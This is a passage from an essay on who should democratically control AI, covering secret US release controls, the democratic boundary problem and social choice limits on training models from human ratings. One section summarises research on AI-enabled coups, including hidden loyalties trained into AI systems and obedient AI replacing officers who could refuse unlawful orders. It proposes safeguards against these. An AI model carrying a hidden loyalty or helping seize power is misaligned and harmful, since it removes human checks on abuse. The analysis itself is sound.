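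The public has a claim to decide about shared dangers, and a model that could help attackers break into hospitals or power grids is clearly one. An executive can also act within days, which a legislature rarely can. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this system arbitrary and suggests that the administration may have been pursuing its feud with Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders can neither confirm that suspicion nor rule it out.

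The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy weakens the democratic case for the framework more than the lack of a vote does. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they know about it and know what the rule was. In an example from the Center for American Progress, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out.

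Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But when a company agrees to a request, there may be no order for a judge to strike down. Congress has given the executive branch broad power over exports, and the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual judicial review.

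It is reasonable to keep some details secret, because a full list of tests might help a developer cheat on them or show an attacker what a model can do. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing the thresholds that trigger a review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. A president could then act almost as quickly, and people outside the executive could correct a mistake.

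### AI and the seizure of state power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a more serious reason to worry about state control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to fire and officials have to process arrests, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a ruler no longer needs those people. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or somebody might train a hidden loyalty into them. A small group might also have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, planning or designing weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could threaten even established democracies in these ways.

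Many people who can each refuse an unlawful order are a better safeguard than many copies of one AI system. Suppose an order needs a hundred officers and fails if any of them refuses. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the order fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. If a hundred copies of an AI system with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing replace the officers, they will probably all respond alike, and the order fails only about 5 per cent of the time. The true difference would be smaller, because real plots can survive some refusals and frightened officers often copy one another.

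Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are the uses of AI that would most directly replace people who might refuse orders. By this argument, Anthropic's restrictions were a check on the state, whether or not a company should impose them. The check was weak, since the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. Government control over model releases could weaken such checks further. The James Madison Institute points out that if a lab needs the White House's approval before it can earn anything from a model, an administration can demand concessions, including over what the model says.

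Private control already lacks these checks. Nobody elects a chief executive, and the First Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from silencing critics on its own platform. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count company leaders among the people who might attempt a coup, for example by building hidden loyalties into systems they sell to an army. These are convincing reasons not to simply leave AI to its developers, but they don't make it safe to hand the same systems to a president. A company cannot lawfully jail its opponents or send troops into a city, but a government already has police and an army, and with obedient AI it would need fewer people's consent to misuse them.

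The risk is therefore greatest where one person controls both the state's use of force and AI that nobody else can inspect or refuse to supply. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable models. A legislature could require all of this of both companies and the executive, but it would have to act early, because a vote to take power back might have no effect once a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

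## Who "we" are: rules for deciding whose voice counts

Both sides in the dispute over Claude had Americans in mind. Hegseth appealed to the American people, and Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance protected only Americans. When the Commerce Department's export controls cut off Mythos and Fable in June, foreigners lost access too, but they had no vote in US elections. Whether the public controls AI therefore depends on who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision.

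The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem. He observed that democracy always refers to a definite self-governing community, but that democratic theory gives little guidance on who belongs to it. Most existing borders came from war, accident or decree.

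Changing who gets a say can reverse a decision. Suppose a country of 100 citizens is deciding whether to let AI take over its call-centre work. Fifty of the citizens use the call centres. Another 100 people, who live abroad, answer the phones and would lose their jobs.

| Who votes | For AI | Against AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 users | 45 | 5 |
| All 100 citizens, including the users | 60 | 40 |
| The citizens and the 100 foreign workers | 70 | 130 |
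| The same 200 people, with each worker's vote counting five times | 110 | 490 |

### Voting on who may vote

If the people involved voted on whether to include the workers, the result could depend on who was allowed to vote. Suppose everyone backs the electorate that will give them the result they want. The 60 citizens who favour AI vote to keep the workers out, and the 40 who oppose it vote to let them in, so a vote among citizens excludes the workers by 60 to 40. If the workers vote too, they get in by 130 to 70. Since each electorate would choose itself, deciding between them would take another vote, and someone would have to decide who could take part in that one.

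Voting on who gets to vote leads to an infinite regress, because someone must first decide who can take part in that vote. The political theorist David Miller concludes in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022) that a bounded democracy cannot be "democratic all the way down". At some point, a principle or a historical accident has to settle who votes.

### Citizens and users

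Most countries leave the matter to their existing citizens. This rule is practical because countries already have an electoral register and a government that voters can remove. Plans for national ownership of AI companies usually adopt it too. One defence of the rule is that all borders are partly accidental, so changing them would only replace one arbitrary line with another. Miller replies that new borders have sometimes helped democracy by separating populations that could not make decisions together as one people.

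The rule also gives a great deal of power to whoever got the vote first. Goodin (2024) recalls in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* that radicals hoped the middle-class men who gained the vote in Britain in 1832 would help others gain it. Many of the new voters preferred to keep things as they were. Each additional voter makes every existing vote count for a little less, so existing voters are not impartial judges of who should be allowed to vote.

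Many people who live in a country cannot vote there because they are not citizens. *The case for residence based voting* (James, 2025) sets out arguments for giving all residents the vote. Parties concentrate on people who can vote, and journalists tend to follow the parties, so the problems of people who can't may get little public discussion. A migrant whose job application is screened by software has as much reason to care about the rules for that software as a citizen. Giving all residents the vote would help the migrant but still exclude the call-centre workers abroad.

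Goodin thinks there was once a good reason to define electorates by territory. People who live near one another usually deal with one another more often, more deeply, on a wider range of matters and with more certainty than with distant strangers, so they have more reason to make rules together. In a country as isolated as Japan was before Commodore Perry arrived in the 1850s, the residents were also the people its laws bound and affected. Distance now matters much less. The workers in the example may speak to the country's citizens all day, but only about a narrow range of subjects. On Goodin's argument, that might justify giving them a vote on certain kinds of law but not on everything.

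A company might prefer to consult its users, who know its product and experience its faults. In the example, users approve of AI by nine to one, but the other 50 citizens oppose it by 35 to 15, and nobody has asked the workers. If only users vote, the company can also influence who votes, because it decides where to offer the product and what to charge.

### Everyone subject to the law

The all-subjected principle gives a vote on a law to everyone who would be subject to it, and to nobody else. It is based on self-government, which requires the people who make the rules to be those who must obey them. Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, appealed to it when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

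A law can harm people who are not subject to it. *Should Irregular Immigrants Be (Rapidly) Enfranchised?* gives the example of a German law that makes factories build chimneys tall enough to carry their smoke to Scandinavia. The law affects Scandinavians but imposes no duty on them. Likewise, a law on who may answer the country's calls binds the companies that operate there, but not the call-centre workers abroad who lose their jobs.

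Supporters of the principle like it partly because it seems to give the vote to roughly the people who already have it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the best account of being subject to a law has serious difficulties. Their working paper in Bowman's collection shows how much depends on the way one reads a law. Take a law that requires employers in a country to test their hiring software for bias. It has a condition *C* (being an employer there who uses such software) and a required action *A* (testing it). There are two ways to state the duty:

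- Narrow scope: for every person *x*, if *x* meets *C*, then *x* has a duty to do *A*.
- Wide scope: every person *x* has a duty to do *A* if *x* meets *C*.

On the narrow reading, only employers who use the software have a duty, so only they, and not job applicants, may vote on the law. Applied to AI, this reading could hand many decisions back to the companies. On the wide reading, everyone in the world has the duty and so may vote, although people who employ nobody fulfil it without doing anything.

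A mixed reading defines the place narrowly and the activity broadly. Everyone in the country then has a vote, which is close to current practice. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this includes people for the wrong reason. In their example, Bavarians who eat sausages would get a vote on a sausage law because they might make sausages one day, not because a bad sausage might poison them. Job applicants would likewise get a vote on hiring software because they might become employers.

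Countries also make laws that apply beyond their borders. American law forbids anyone, anywhere, to give material support to terrorists. The European Union's AI Act binds developers outside Europe that put their systems on the European market. If being liable under such laws entitles someone to a vote, the all-subjected principle extends the electorate far beyond a country's residents.

Miller thinks these remote possibilities are not the kind of subjection that matters. A state's residents live under a whole body of laws that opens some options to them and closes others, while most foreigners will never notice its law on terrorism. When a state reaches too far, he would rather it stop than give foreigners the vote. He has also suggested that outsiders would have a claim if a significant portion of a state's laws applied to them. Goodin and Arrhenius answer that counting laws is a poor test,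 because a few laws with heavy penalties may matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Judging which laws matter most requires asking how much they affect people, so Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating subjection as a special case of being affected.

Miller shows that living under a state's laws is a particularly strong reason for having a vote there, since residents can rarely avoid those laws. But that doesn't prove it is the only reason. The country can take away the foreign workers' living by handing its calls to AI, even though they have never been subject to its laws.

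### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A version of the idea appears in the sixth-century legal code of the emperor Justinian. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle's modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 called it probably the best general rule available for deciding whom to include. Dahl also saw that it might extend the vote beyond national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

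The principle appeals to many people who write about AI. Seger and colleagues say democratic governance aims to make decisions reflect the will of the people those decisions affect. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that because AI systems influence loans, university admissions and political content, citizens must be able to deliberate on the systems' data and objectives. But many people affected by an AI system are not citizens of the country that regulates it, so the argument supports including them in the public as well.

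Defining who is affected is hard. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* points out that any definition depends on a disputable theory of people's interests, and that adopting one is a political decision. Is a citizen affected if a call takes two minutes longer, or if she dislikes talking to a machine? Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, compares this with the old difficulty of defining harm. A useful definition has to exclude trivial harms and what he calls "nosy" preferences about other people's lives, without letting an official decide what is good for everyone.

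In 2007, Robert Goodin found a deeper problem with the natural rule that the people a decision actually affects should vote on it. Who is affected depends on how the vote turns out, so in the call-centre example the country chooses the wrong electorate either way. If only citizens vote, AI wins and the workers lose their jobs, so they were affected and should have had a vote. If the workers vote too, AI loses and their lives go on as before, so they were not affected and should not have voted.

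Counting the people whom a decision will *probably* affect does not fully solve the problem, because who will probably be affected also depends on who votes. AI would probably win a vote among the citizens alone but lose if the workers voted too. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible result could affect. This gives the workers a vote whether or not they would win, which seems right.

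The many possible results make this difficult. The country could also keep the call centres and pay more for them, or move them to a third country, where other people would gain the jobs. Voters could propose further options, and whoever controls the list of options has power over everyone those options might affect. Lagerspetz adds that the country could use any money or time it spends on one purpose for another. Almost everyone in the world could be affected by at least one possible use of that money. Goodin accepts the conclusion that, ideally, almost everybody on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

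### A vote for all humanity

A worldwide demos can also rest on the simpler idea that all people count equally. That idea is attractive for a danger such as an AI-designed pandemic, from which no border would protect anyone, but much less so for a decision about one country's telephones. Lagerspetz observes that even keen supporters of world government would want it to handle only a few truly global issues. Goodin concedes that his ideal is "wildly impractical" and suggests looking for the closest practical approximation.

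But it isn't clear what would count as close. Suppose a decision affects the whole world and the world cannot vote on it. Lagerspetz argues that a national vote is not automatically the next best option, even though it would include more of the affected people than a town vote. Whatever makes a global vote unworkable or unfair may also count against a national one. If so, we can no longer use the principle to draw the line, which was the reason for adopting it.

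Letting unaffected people vote can overturn the choice of those affected, even if the unaffected vote at random. Goodin does not worry about including too many people, because he argues that those with no interest at stake will either abstain or vote at random, and that random votes will cancel out. They cancel only approximately. Suppose 1,000 affected people favour a proposal by 600 to 400, and a million unaffected people vote by tossing coins. The typical gap between yes and no votes among the million is about 1,000, much larger than the affected people's majority of 200, so the proposal would lose about 42 per cent of the time.

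People could avoid this by abstaining on matters that barely concern them, but they often vote anyway. Lagerspetz mentions trivial or mistaken interests and old prejudices as reasons. If including everyone did no harm, he notes, a region would have no reason to ask for self-government, because its larger neighbours would never get in its way.

### Affected people without a claim to vote

A more basic problem with the principle is that people can have a great deal at stake in a decision without having any right to help make it. A job may matter enormously to the applicants, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Miller gives another example that is uncomfortably close to the call centres. When several firms bid for a government contract, their employees may lose their jobs, yet they should have no part in awarding it. He thinks these people can normally demand only that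 the decision-makers properly consider their interests.

The foreign call-centre workers, whose firm is about to lose a contract to an AI supplier, arguably have no more right to a vote than the staff of any firm that a rival undercuts. This is a strong argument against letting them decide a single purchase, but a weaker one when a government decides the future of a whole industry. Domestic employees whose firm loses a contract can usually vote on their country's rules for contracts and its support for the unemployed. The foreign workers can vote on neither, and their own government may be too poor to help.

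Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, tries to separate serious claims from the rest by limiting the principle to interests in self-development (building one's abilities) and self-determination (governing one's own life together with others). This deals with an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that a woman's choice of husband deeply affects the suitors she rejects. Letting them vote on it would destroy her self-determination, so Warren's version gives them no claim. Most people's work matters a great deal to both interests, so the call-centre workers would probably have a claim to influence on his account, though he does not think that influence always has to be a vote.

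### Votes weighted by stake

Equal votes can be unfair when some people have far more at stake than others. In the call-centre example, a citizen may lose a little convenience while a worker loses an income. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose giving each person a vote in proportion to their stake in that particular decision. If *sᵢ* measures how much the decision affects person *i*, that person's share of the vote is

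*wᵢ* = *sᵢ* / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*).

Angell and Huseby illustrate this with three people who vote on three proposals. Each person cares immensely about one proposal and very slightly about the other two, and votes for the first and against the others. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one, so everyone is defeated on the matter they care about most. If the stakes are unequal enough, weighting votes by stakes lets all three pass. Angell and Huseby base their rule on personal autonomy, or people's control over their own lives, and weighted voting gives each of the three more control.

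If each worker's stake is five times a citizen's, the workers hold 500 of the 600 votes. They could defeat the change by 450 to 150 even if every citizen favoured it. Still, the weights matter less in this example than the decision to include the workers, because the workers would change the result even if each of their votes counted for only slightly more than a quarter of a citizen's.

Democratic control normally requires an equal say, and votes in proportion to stakes seem to violate that. Angell and Huseby reply that one person, one vote is fair only when people's stakes are roughly equal. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca disagree, and propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. If every citizen spread a vote evenly over five decisions and every worker put a whole vote on the call centres, AI would lose by 98 to 22, the same proportion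 as 490 to 110.

Goodin and Tanasoca also count a vote in a powerful country as worth more than a vote in a weak one. Angell and Huseby object with the example of a French and a Swedish voter who each fall in love with an Australian. Australian visa rules matter equally to both, but the French voter would have less say in them because France is more powerful. They also reject a proposal by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey to give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to, because it would build one theory of justice into the voting system before anyone had voted on it.

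Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes could give the rich more power, since the owner of an AI company may stand to lose billions. Angell and Huseby answer that losing money is not the same as losing control over one's life. They would often give more weight to people who have little control over their lives, so a small group that might lose its traditional way of life could outweigh a billionaire. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

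That is reasonable in theory, but someone would have to measure the stakes. A worker about to retire has less to lose than one with three children, and measuring such differences for everybody would require an intrusive inquiry. The owner could hire experts to argue for a higher weight, which most workers could not do. Angell and Huseby present their rule as an ideal, and it works better as an ideal than as a voting procedure. It shows why a 60 to 40 majority of citizens may be a poor reason to ignore the workers, but letting any official decide how many votes each person deserves would be dangerous.

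### The value of a lasting people

Another reason to keep electorates bounded is that democracy works better among people who make many decisions together. Miller argues that political equality takes time because every single vote leaves someone on the losing side. Over many decisions, a member can expect to win more often than not, as long as the same majority does not win every time. An electorate assembled for one decision gives the losers no later chance to win. Miller also stresses solidarity, which makes people willing to obey laws they voted against and reluctant to impose laws that others would find unbearable.

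This counts against adding the 100 workers to the electorate. Their side would win 130 to 70, the citizens would pay for the result, and the two groups might never decide anything together again. But excluding the workers leaves them even worse off, because they lose this decision and have no chance to win a later one. As Warren points out, people outside a country can experience its democratic decisions as domination. Solidarity among citizens explains why they should govern themselves together, but it does not entitle them to ignore the harm they do to others.

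Miller separates the question of who belongs to the electorate from the questions of where its decisions apply and which subjects it may decide. If a decision affects too many outsiders, a country can admit them to the electorate, stop the decision from affecting them, or move the subject to another body. For the call centres, the two governments could negotiate a slower change or money for retraining. The workers could then vote out their representatives, provided their country is a democracy. Miller accepts that some international rules may be legitimate even though no electorate controls them directly.

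### People who cannot vote

Some of those affected by AI could not use a vote. Lagerspetz limits his version of the all-affected principle to competent adults, which excludes children, animals and future generations. Their inability to use a vote is a reason not to give them one, but it hardly justifies disregarding them. Children use chatbots, and they will live with today's decisions about AI for longer than most voters. Age limits can also look arbitrary. Goodin and Arrhenius ask why an American man of 17 should have no vote on the law that will require him to register for military service at 18.

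Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that "guardian angels" could represent future people by voting in their interests. He finds that this would make some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. A rule about who may vote would then settle one of the most disputed questions in ethics. Lagerspetz regards such guardians as a way to improve decisions rather than a form of participation, because people who don't yet exist cannot choose or dismiss their representatives.

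Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, denies that we can affect people who will live several generations from now. A familiar reason is that today's decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. Nobody could then complain that a policy had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Distant generations may therefore have no claim to a vote under the all-affected principle, but this would be a poor justification for leaving them a ruined world.

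AI systems might one day have their own claim to a voice. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue in Bowman's collection that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes them simply for being artificial. A system would need political agency, the ability to judge or act intentionally in politics. It would also need what they call patiency, meaning that it is the kind of being whose interests count. Pursuing a goal cannot be enough for patiency, because viruses would then qualify too. If the ability to feel is enough, many animals have patiency, but they lack the agency to vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are uncertain whether AI systems will ever meet both conditions.

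### Different publics for different decisions

Different publics can make different decisions about AI. Oxford City Council decides how to collect the city's rubbish but has no authority over its health services, and few people find that undemocratic. Warren imagines overlapping publics for matters such as trade, migration and climate change, and points to treaty organisations and United Nations agencies as partial examples. A school's parents and teachers could choose its AI tutor, while a national legislature sets the rules for software that decides on welfare benefits. Countries could agree by treaty on limits for models that might help someone start a pandemic.

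There is a limit to how finely decisions can be divided this way. Fung and Gray cite Dahl's finding that the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 separate political bodies and that the residents of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. Few citizens could keep track of so many bodies, and organised interests would have an advantage because a company can pay people to attend every meeting. A new public for every decision would also destroy the continuity that Miller values. A few lasting bodies with different responsibilities would be more realistic.

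Fung and Gray mention ways for people outside a body to influence it: the right to speak at its meetings, union representation, and laws that oblige decision-makers to review the effects on everyone concerned. They report that many supporters of the all-affected principle would apply it to companies as well as governments. An AI company could therefore owe a hearing to people who have never used its products. But if those people have no power beyond being heard, they depend on the company's goodwill. For the call-centre workers, a court-enforceable right to compensation might be worth more than being consulted, and it would not require the two countries to become a single electorate.

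Someone still has to decide which public gets which decision, and this raises the boundary problem again. A developer may call its hiring software an ordinary product and leave decisions about it to customers, while rejected applicants call it a public matter. A national legislature is usually the best available body to settle the dispute, because it already has authority over both sides and voters can replace its members. It is much less suited to judging claims from abroad, because the people making them cannot vote for its members.

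## Why a group may have no single preference to follow

A legislature or a treaty can settle which public decides, but that public may still have no single preference, even when every member has a clear and consistent opinion. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose whether an AI assistant should refuse questions about doses of illegal drugs, answer them with a warning, or answer them without one.

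| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Simply answer |
| Second | Answer with a warning | Simply answer | Refuse |
| Third | Simply answer | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

Members of the third group think adults deserve a straight answer, and would rather get an honest refusal than a lecture.

If the public compares two rules at a time, refusing beats a warning by two to one, because the first and third groups prefer it. A warning beats simply answering by two to one, because the first and second groups prefer it. But simply answering also beats refusing by two to one. Whichever rule the public adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle, as well as the jury theorem that can make majorities look reliable.

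A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose the public votes between two of the rules, then between the winner and the third. The rule held back for the second round always wins. A company that ran the vote could therefore get whichever rule it wanted while counting every ballot correctly.

### How common cycles are

Cycles are rare in real elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for candidates who would beat every rival head to head. They found one in 536 of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and in all 328 Australian elections they examined. One exception was a 2022 school board race in Oakland. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials still declared Hutchinson the winner, because the counting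 rule produces a winner even when there is a cycle.

Votes about AI may be less likely to produce a clear winner. Only 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls, most of them small, had an option that beat every other option head-to-head, though some of the rest may have been ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a clear winner in 86 per cent of a large collection of rankings, but in only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities.

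An assistant can answer a question in countless ways, which makes cycles more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) models people's rankings as partly random. In this model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. With three raters, the chance that one answer beats all the others shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make it about ten times smaller. Real opinions are less random than this, since even people who disagree about drugs mostly agree that a garbled answer is worse than a clear one.

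When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them. Refusing would have to score higher than giving a warning, giving a warning higher than simply answering, and simply answering higher than refusing.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with a fault of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences can be combined into a group decision. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet five conditions:

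1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. The group's ranking is consistent. If it puts refusing above a warning and a warning above answering, it also puts refusing above answering.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
5. There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

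No rule meets all five. Majority voting breaks the second condition when it produces a cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's discovery.

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule it covers will fail at least one of its conditions for some possible set of opinions. A rule may still work well with the opinions people actually hold, so the theorem doesn't show that groups never have a preference. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions. It also covers only rules that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel.

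It is not an argument for company control either. An owner who decides alone can easily meet the first four conditions but violates the fifth, which forbids a dictator. If a company's directors vote instead, their votes can form cycles like any other group's.

### Training on ratings as a vote

Companies already combine many people's judgments when they train models on human ratings. The usual method treats all the ratings as if they came from one slightly erratic person. It gives each answer a score *u* and assumes that this person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

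*P*(*a* over *b*) = *e*ᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (*e*ᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + *e*ᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾).

The company then finds the scores that best fit the ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, these scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

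A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 100 people rate three ways to answer a question about immigration. Answer A argues for a firm conclusion, B sets out both sides and C declines to discuss it. Sixty people rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 60 people and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins a majority vote. The Borda count gives a different result:

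- A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points.
- B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points.
- C gets 40 × 1 = 40 points.

The training data contains the same result in another form. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, so B gets the higher score.

Including C changes the winner, even though nobody prefers C to B. If the company had shown raters only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. This breaks Arrow's fourth condition, and it lets staff change the winner by choosing which answers to compare. Raters can manipulate the result too. If the sixty who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with 120, against 100 for C and 80 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

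B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and forty people rank A last. Borda counts tend to favour options that most people find acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some chatbots seem like a "safe average". But a company that trains this way has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing, and none of the people it affects chose that rule.

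The equivalence holds under certain conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited ratings, with every pair of answers compared equally often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the scores must also be free to take any values. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training does respect majorities if a single rater judges each comparison. The voting rule a company uses therefore depends on how it collects ratings, which outsiders can rarely check.

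### Mishra's impossibility argument

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI through human ratings while treating all raters equally. This is true only in the weak sense that more than one rule treats raters equally, including majority vote and Borda count. The theorem rules out only a method that meets all of Arrow's conditions at once. A public can therefore choose among several defensible rules, which will sometimes give different results.

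Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions omits the first, that the voting rule must work for any rankings. A public may be able to do without that condition. Suppose everyone sees the three rules on drug questions as running from strict to permissive, with a warning in the middle, and likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that such preferences always produce a head-to-head winner when the number of voters is odd. The cycle arose because the third group ranked the middle rule last.

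Training also differs from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how such differences affect what the classic theorems mean for AI. Each rater typically sees only a few pairs of answers, and the finished model must respond to questions that no rater saw. A theorem about ranking a fixed list of candidates doesn't settle how well a model will answer those questions.

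Mishra's other argument rests on a theorem by Amartya Sen about personal rights. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a scandalous novel that one of them might read. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. So a rule that respects both people's rights can produce an outcome that both like less than an alternative.

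Mishra concludes that a democratic process cannot build an AI system that respects everyone's private preferences, and that any system trained on ratings will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But Sen's conflict arises only because Prude and Lewd each care what the other reads. A public can decide to disregard such "nosy" preferences, as Lagerspetz wanted to do when defining who is affected by a decision. The two men can then use different settings on the same assistant.

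Mishra's advice is sounder than his argument for it. He wants developers to publish the voting rule they use to combine ratings, and to build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody. Publishing the rule would be useful even without Arrow's theorem, because the rule determines whether A or B wins in the immigration example.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for students applying to college, most of whom are well off. Most would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention them less. Low-income students then lose information they need to afford college because, as in any majority vote, many slight preferences can defeat a few strong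 ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the options with the highest average welfare from such comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average welfare that any system could have provided, divided by the average welfare that the trained system provides, in the worst case. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users pick the better of two answers more reliably when the difference is large. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

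(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*⁻ᵝ) / (1 − *e*⁻ᵝ),

where *β* measures how reliably people choose. If people prefer a worthless answer to a perfect one 1 per cent of the time, *β* is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. Even the best method might then provide only 43 per cent of the welfare that was possible.

A small minority with a great deal at stake can produce a loss of this size. Suppose one answer has a value of 1 for 19 per cent of users and no value for the rest. Many other answers each have a value of 0.1 for the remaining 81 per cent and none for the minority. The minority almost always picks its answer, while the majority leans only slightly towards the others, so every comparison between that answer and another is about even. The ratings therefore don't distinguish the minority's answer from the others, even though it provides average welfare of 0.19 and each of the others provides only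 0.08.

Standard training can do worse than the limit. In the simplest setting, its distortion could reach at most 5.5 for the same *β*, but companies also keep the trained model close to its starting version, which can make the worst case grow exponentially with *β*. These figures come from populations constructed to produce high distortion, so they are not measurements of ChatGPT or Claude. Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard training performs when raters compare answers from the model that the company is about to train.

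The method that does reach the limit is Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. On the drug question, the assistant would refuse, warn or simply answer, each a third of the time. This is fair to the three groups, but a user who got a refusal could ask again. The method also gives a minority nothing when one answer beats all the others, so on immigration the assistant would give answer A every time.

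### AI systems as voting rules

Bachmann and colleagues propose judging a finished AI system as a voting rule, whatever method produced it. The possible answers are the candidates, and the people with a stake in the system are the voters. They suggest several tests from social choice theory in addition to equal treatment, which a system can achieve by ignoring everyone. Stating a preference should never leave a person with a worse answer than staying silent. The system should not give an answer if everyone prefers another available one. A stricter test requires the same when only a majority agrees.

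No real system will pass every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting failures over many requests. An auditor could compare the answer a system gives after receiving people's preferences with the one it gives without them. If people prefer the answer given without their preferences, consulting them has made things worse. The tests can also cover a long series of answers. In one example, a chatbot recommends university courses to school leavers. Omitting a university from one answer may be reasonable, but omitting it every time would be unfair if it offers suitable courses.

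A regulator could learn much more from these tests than from a company's assurance that it listened. To run the tests, someone must work out which answers people would prefer from brief statements of what they want. Bachmann and colleagues expect AI models to do much of that work, so the models' mistakes could affect an audit. The tests can also conflict, and then someone must decide which matters most. Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer among the voters, because it chooses the voting rule. A developer that already knew people's views on immigration could choose a majority vote to get A or a Borda count to get B, and call either result democratic.

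### Ways out

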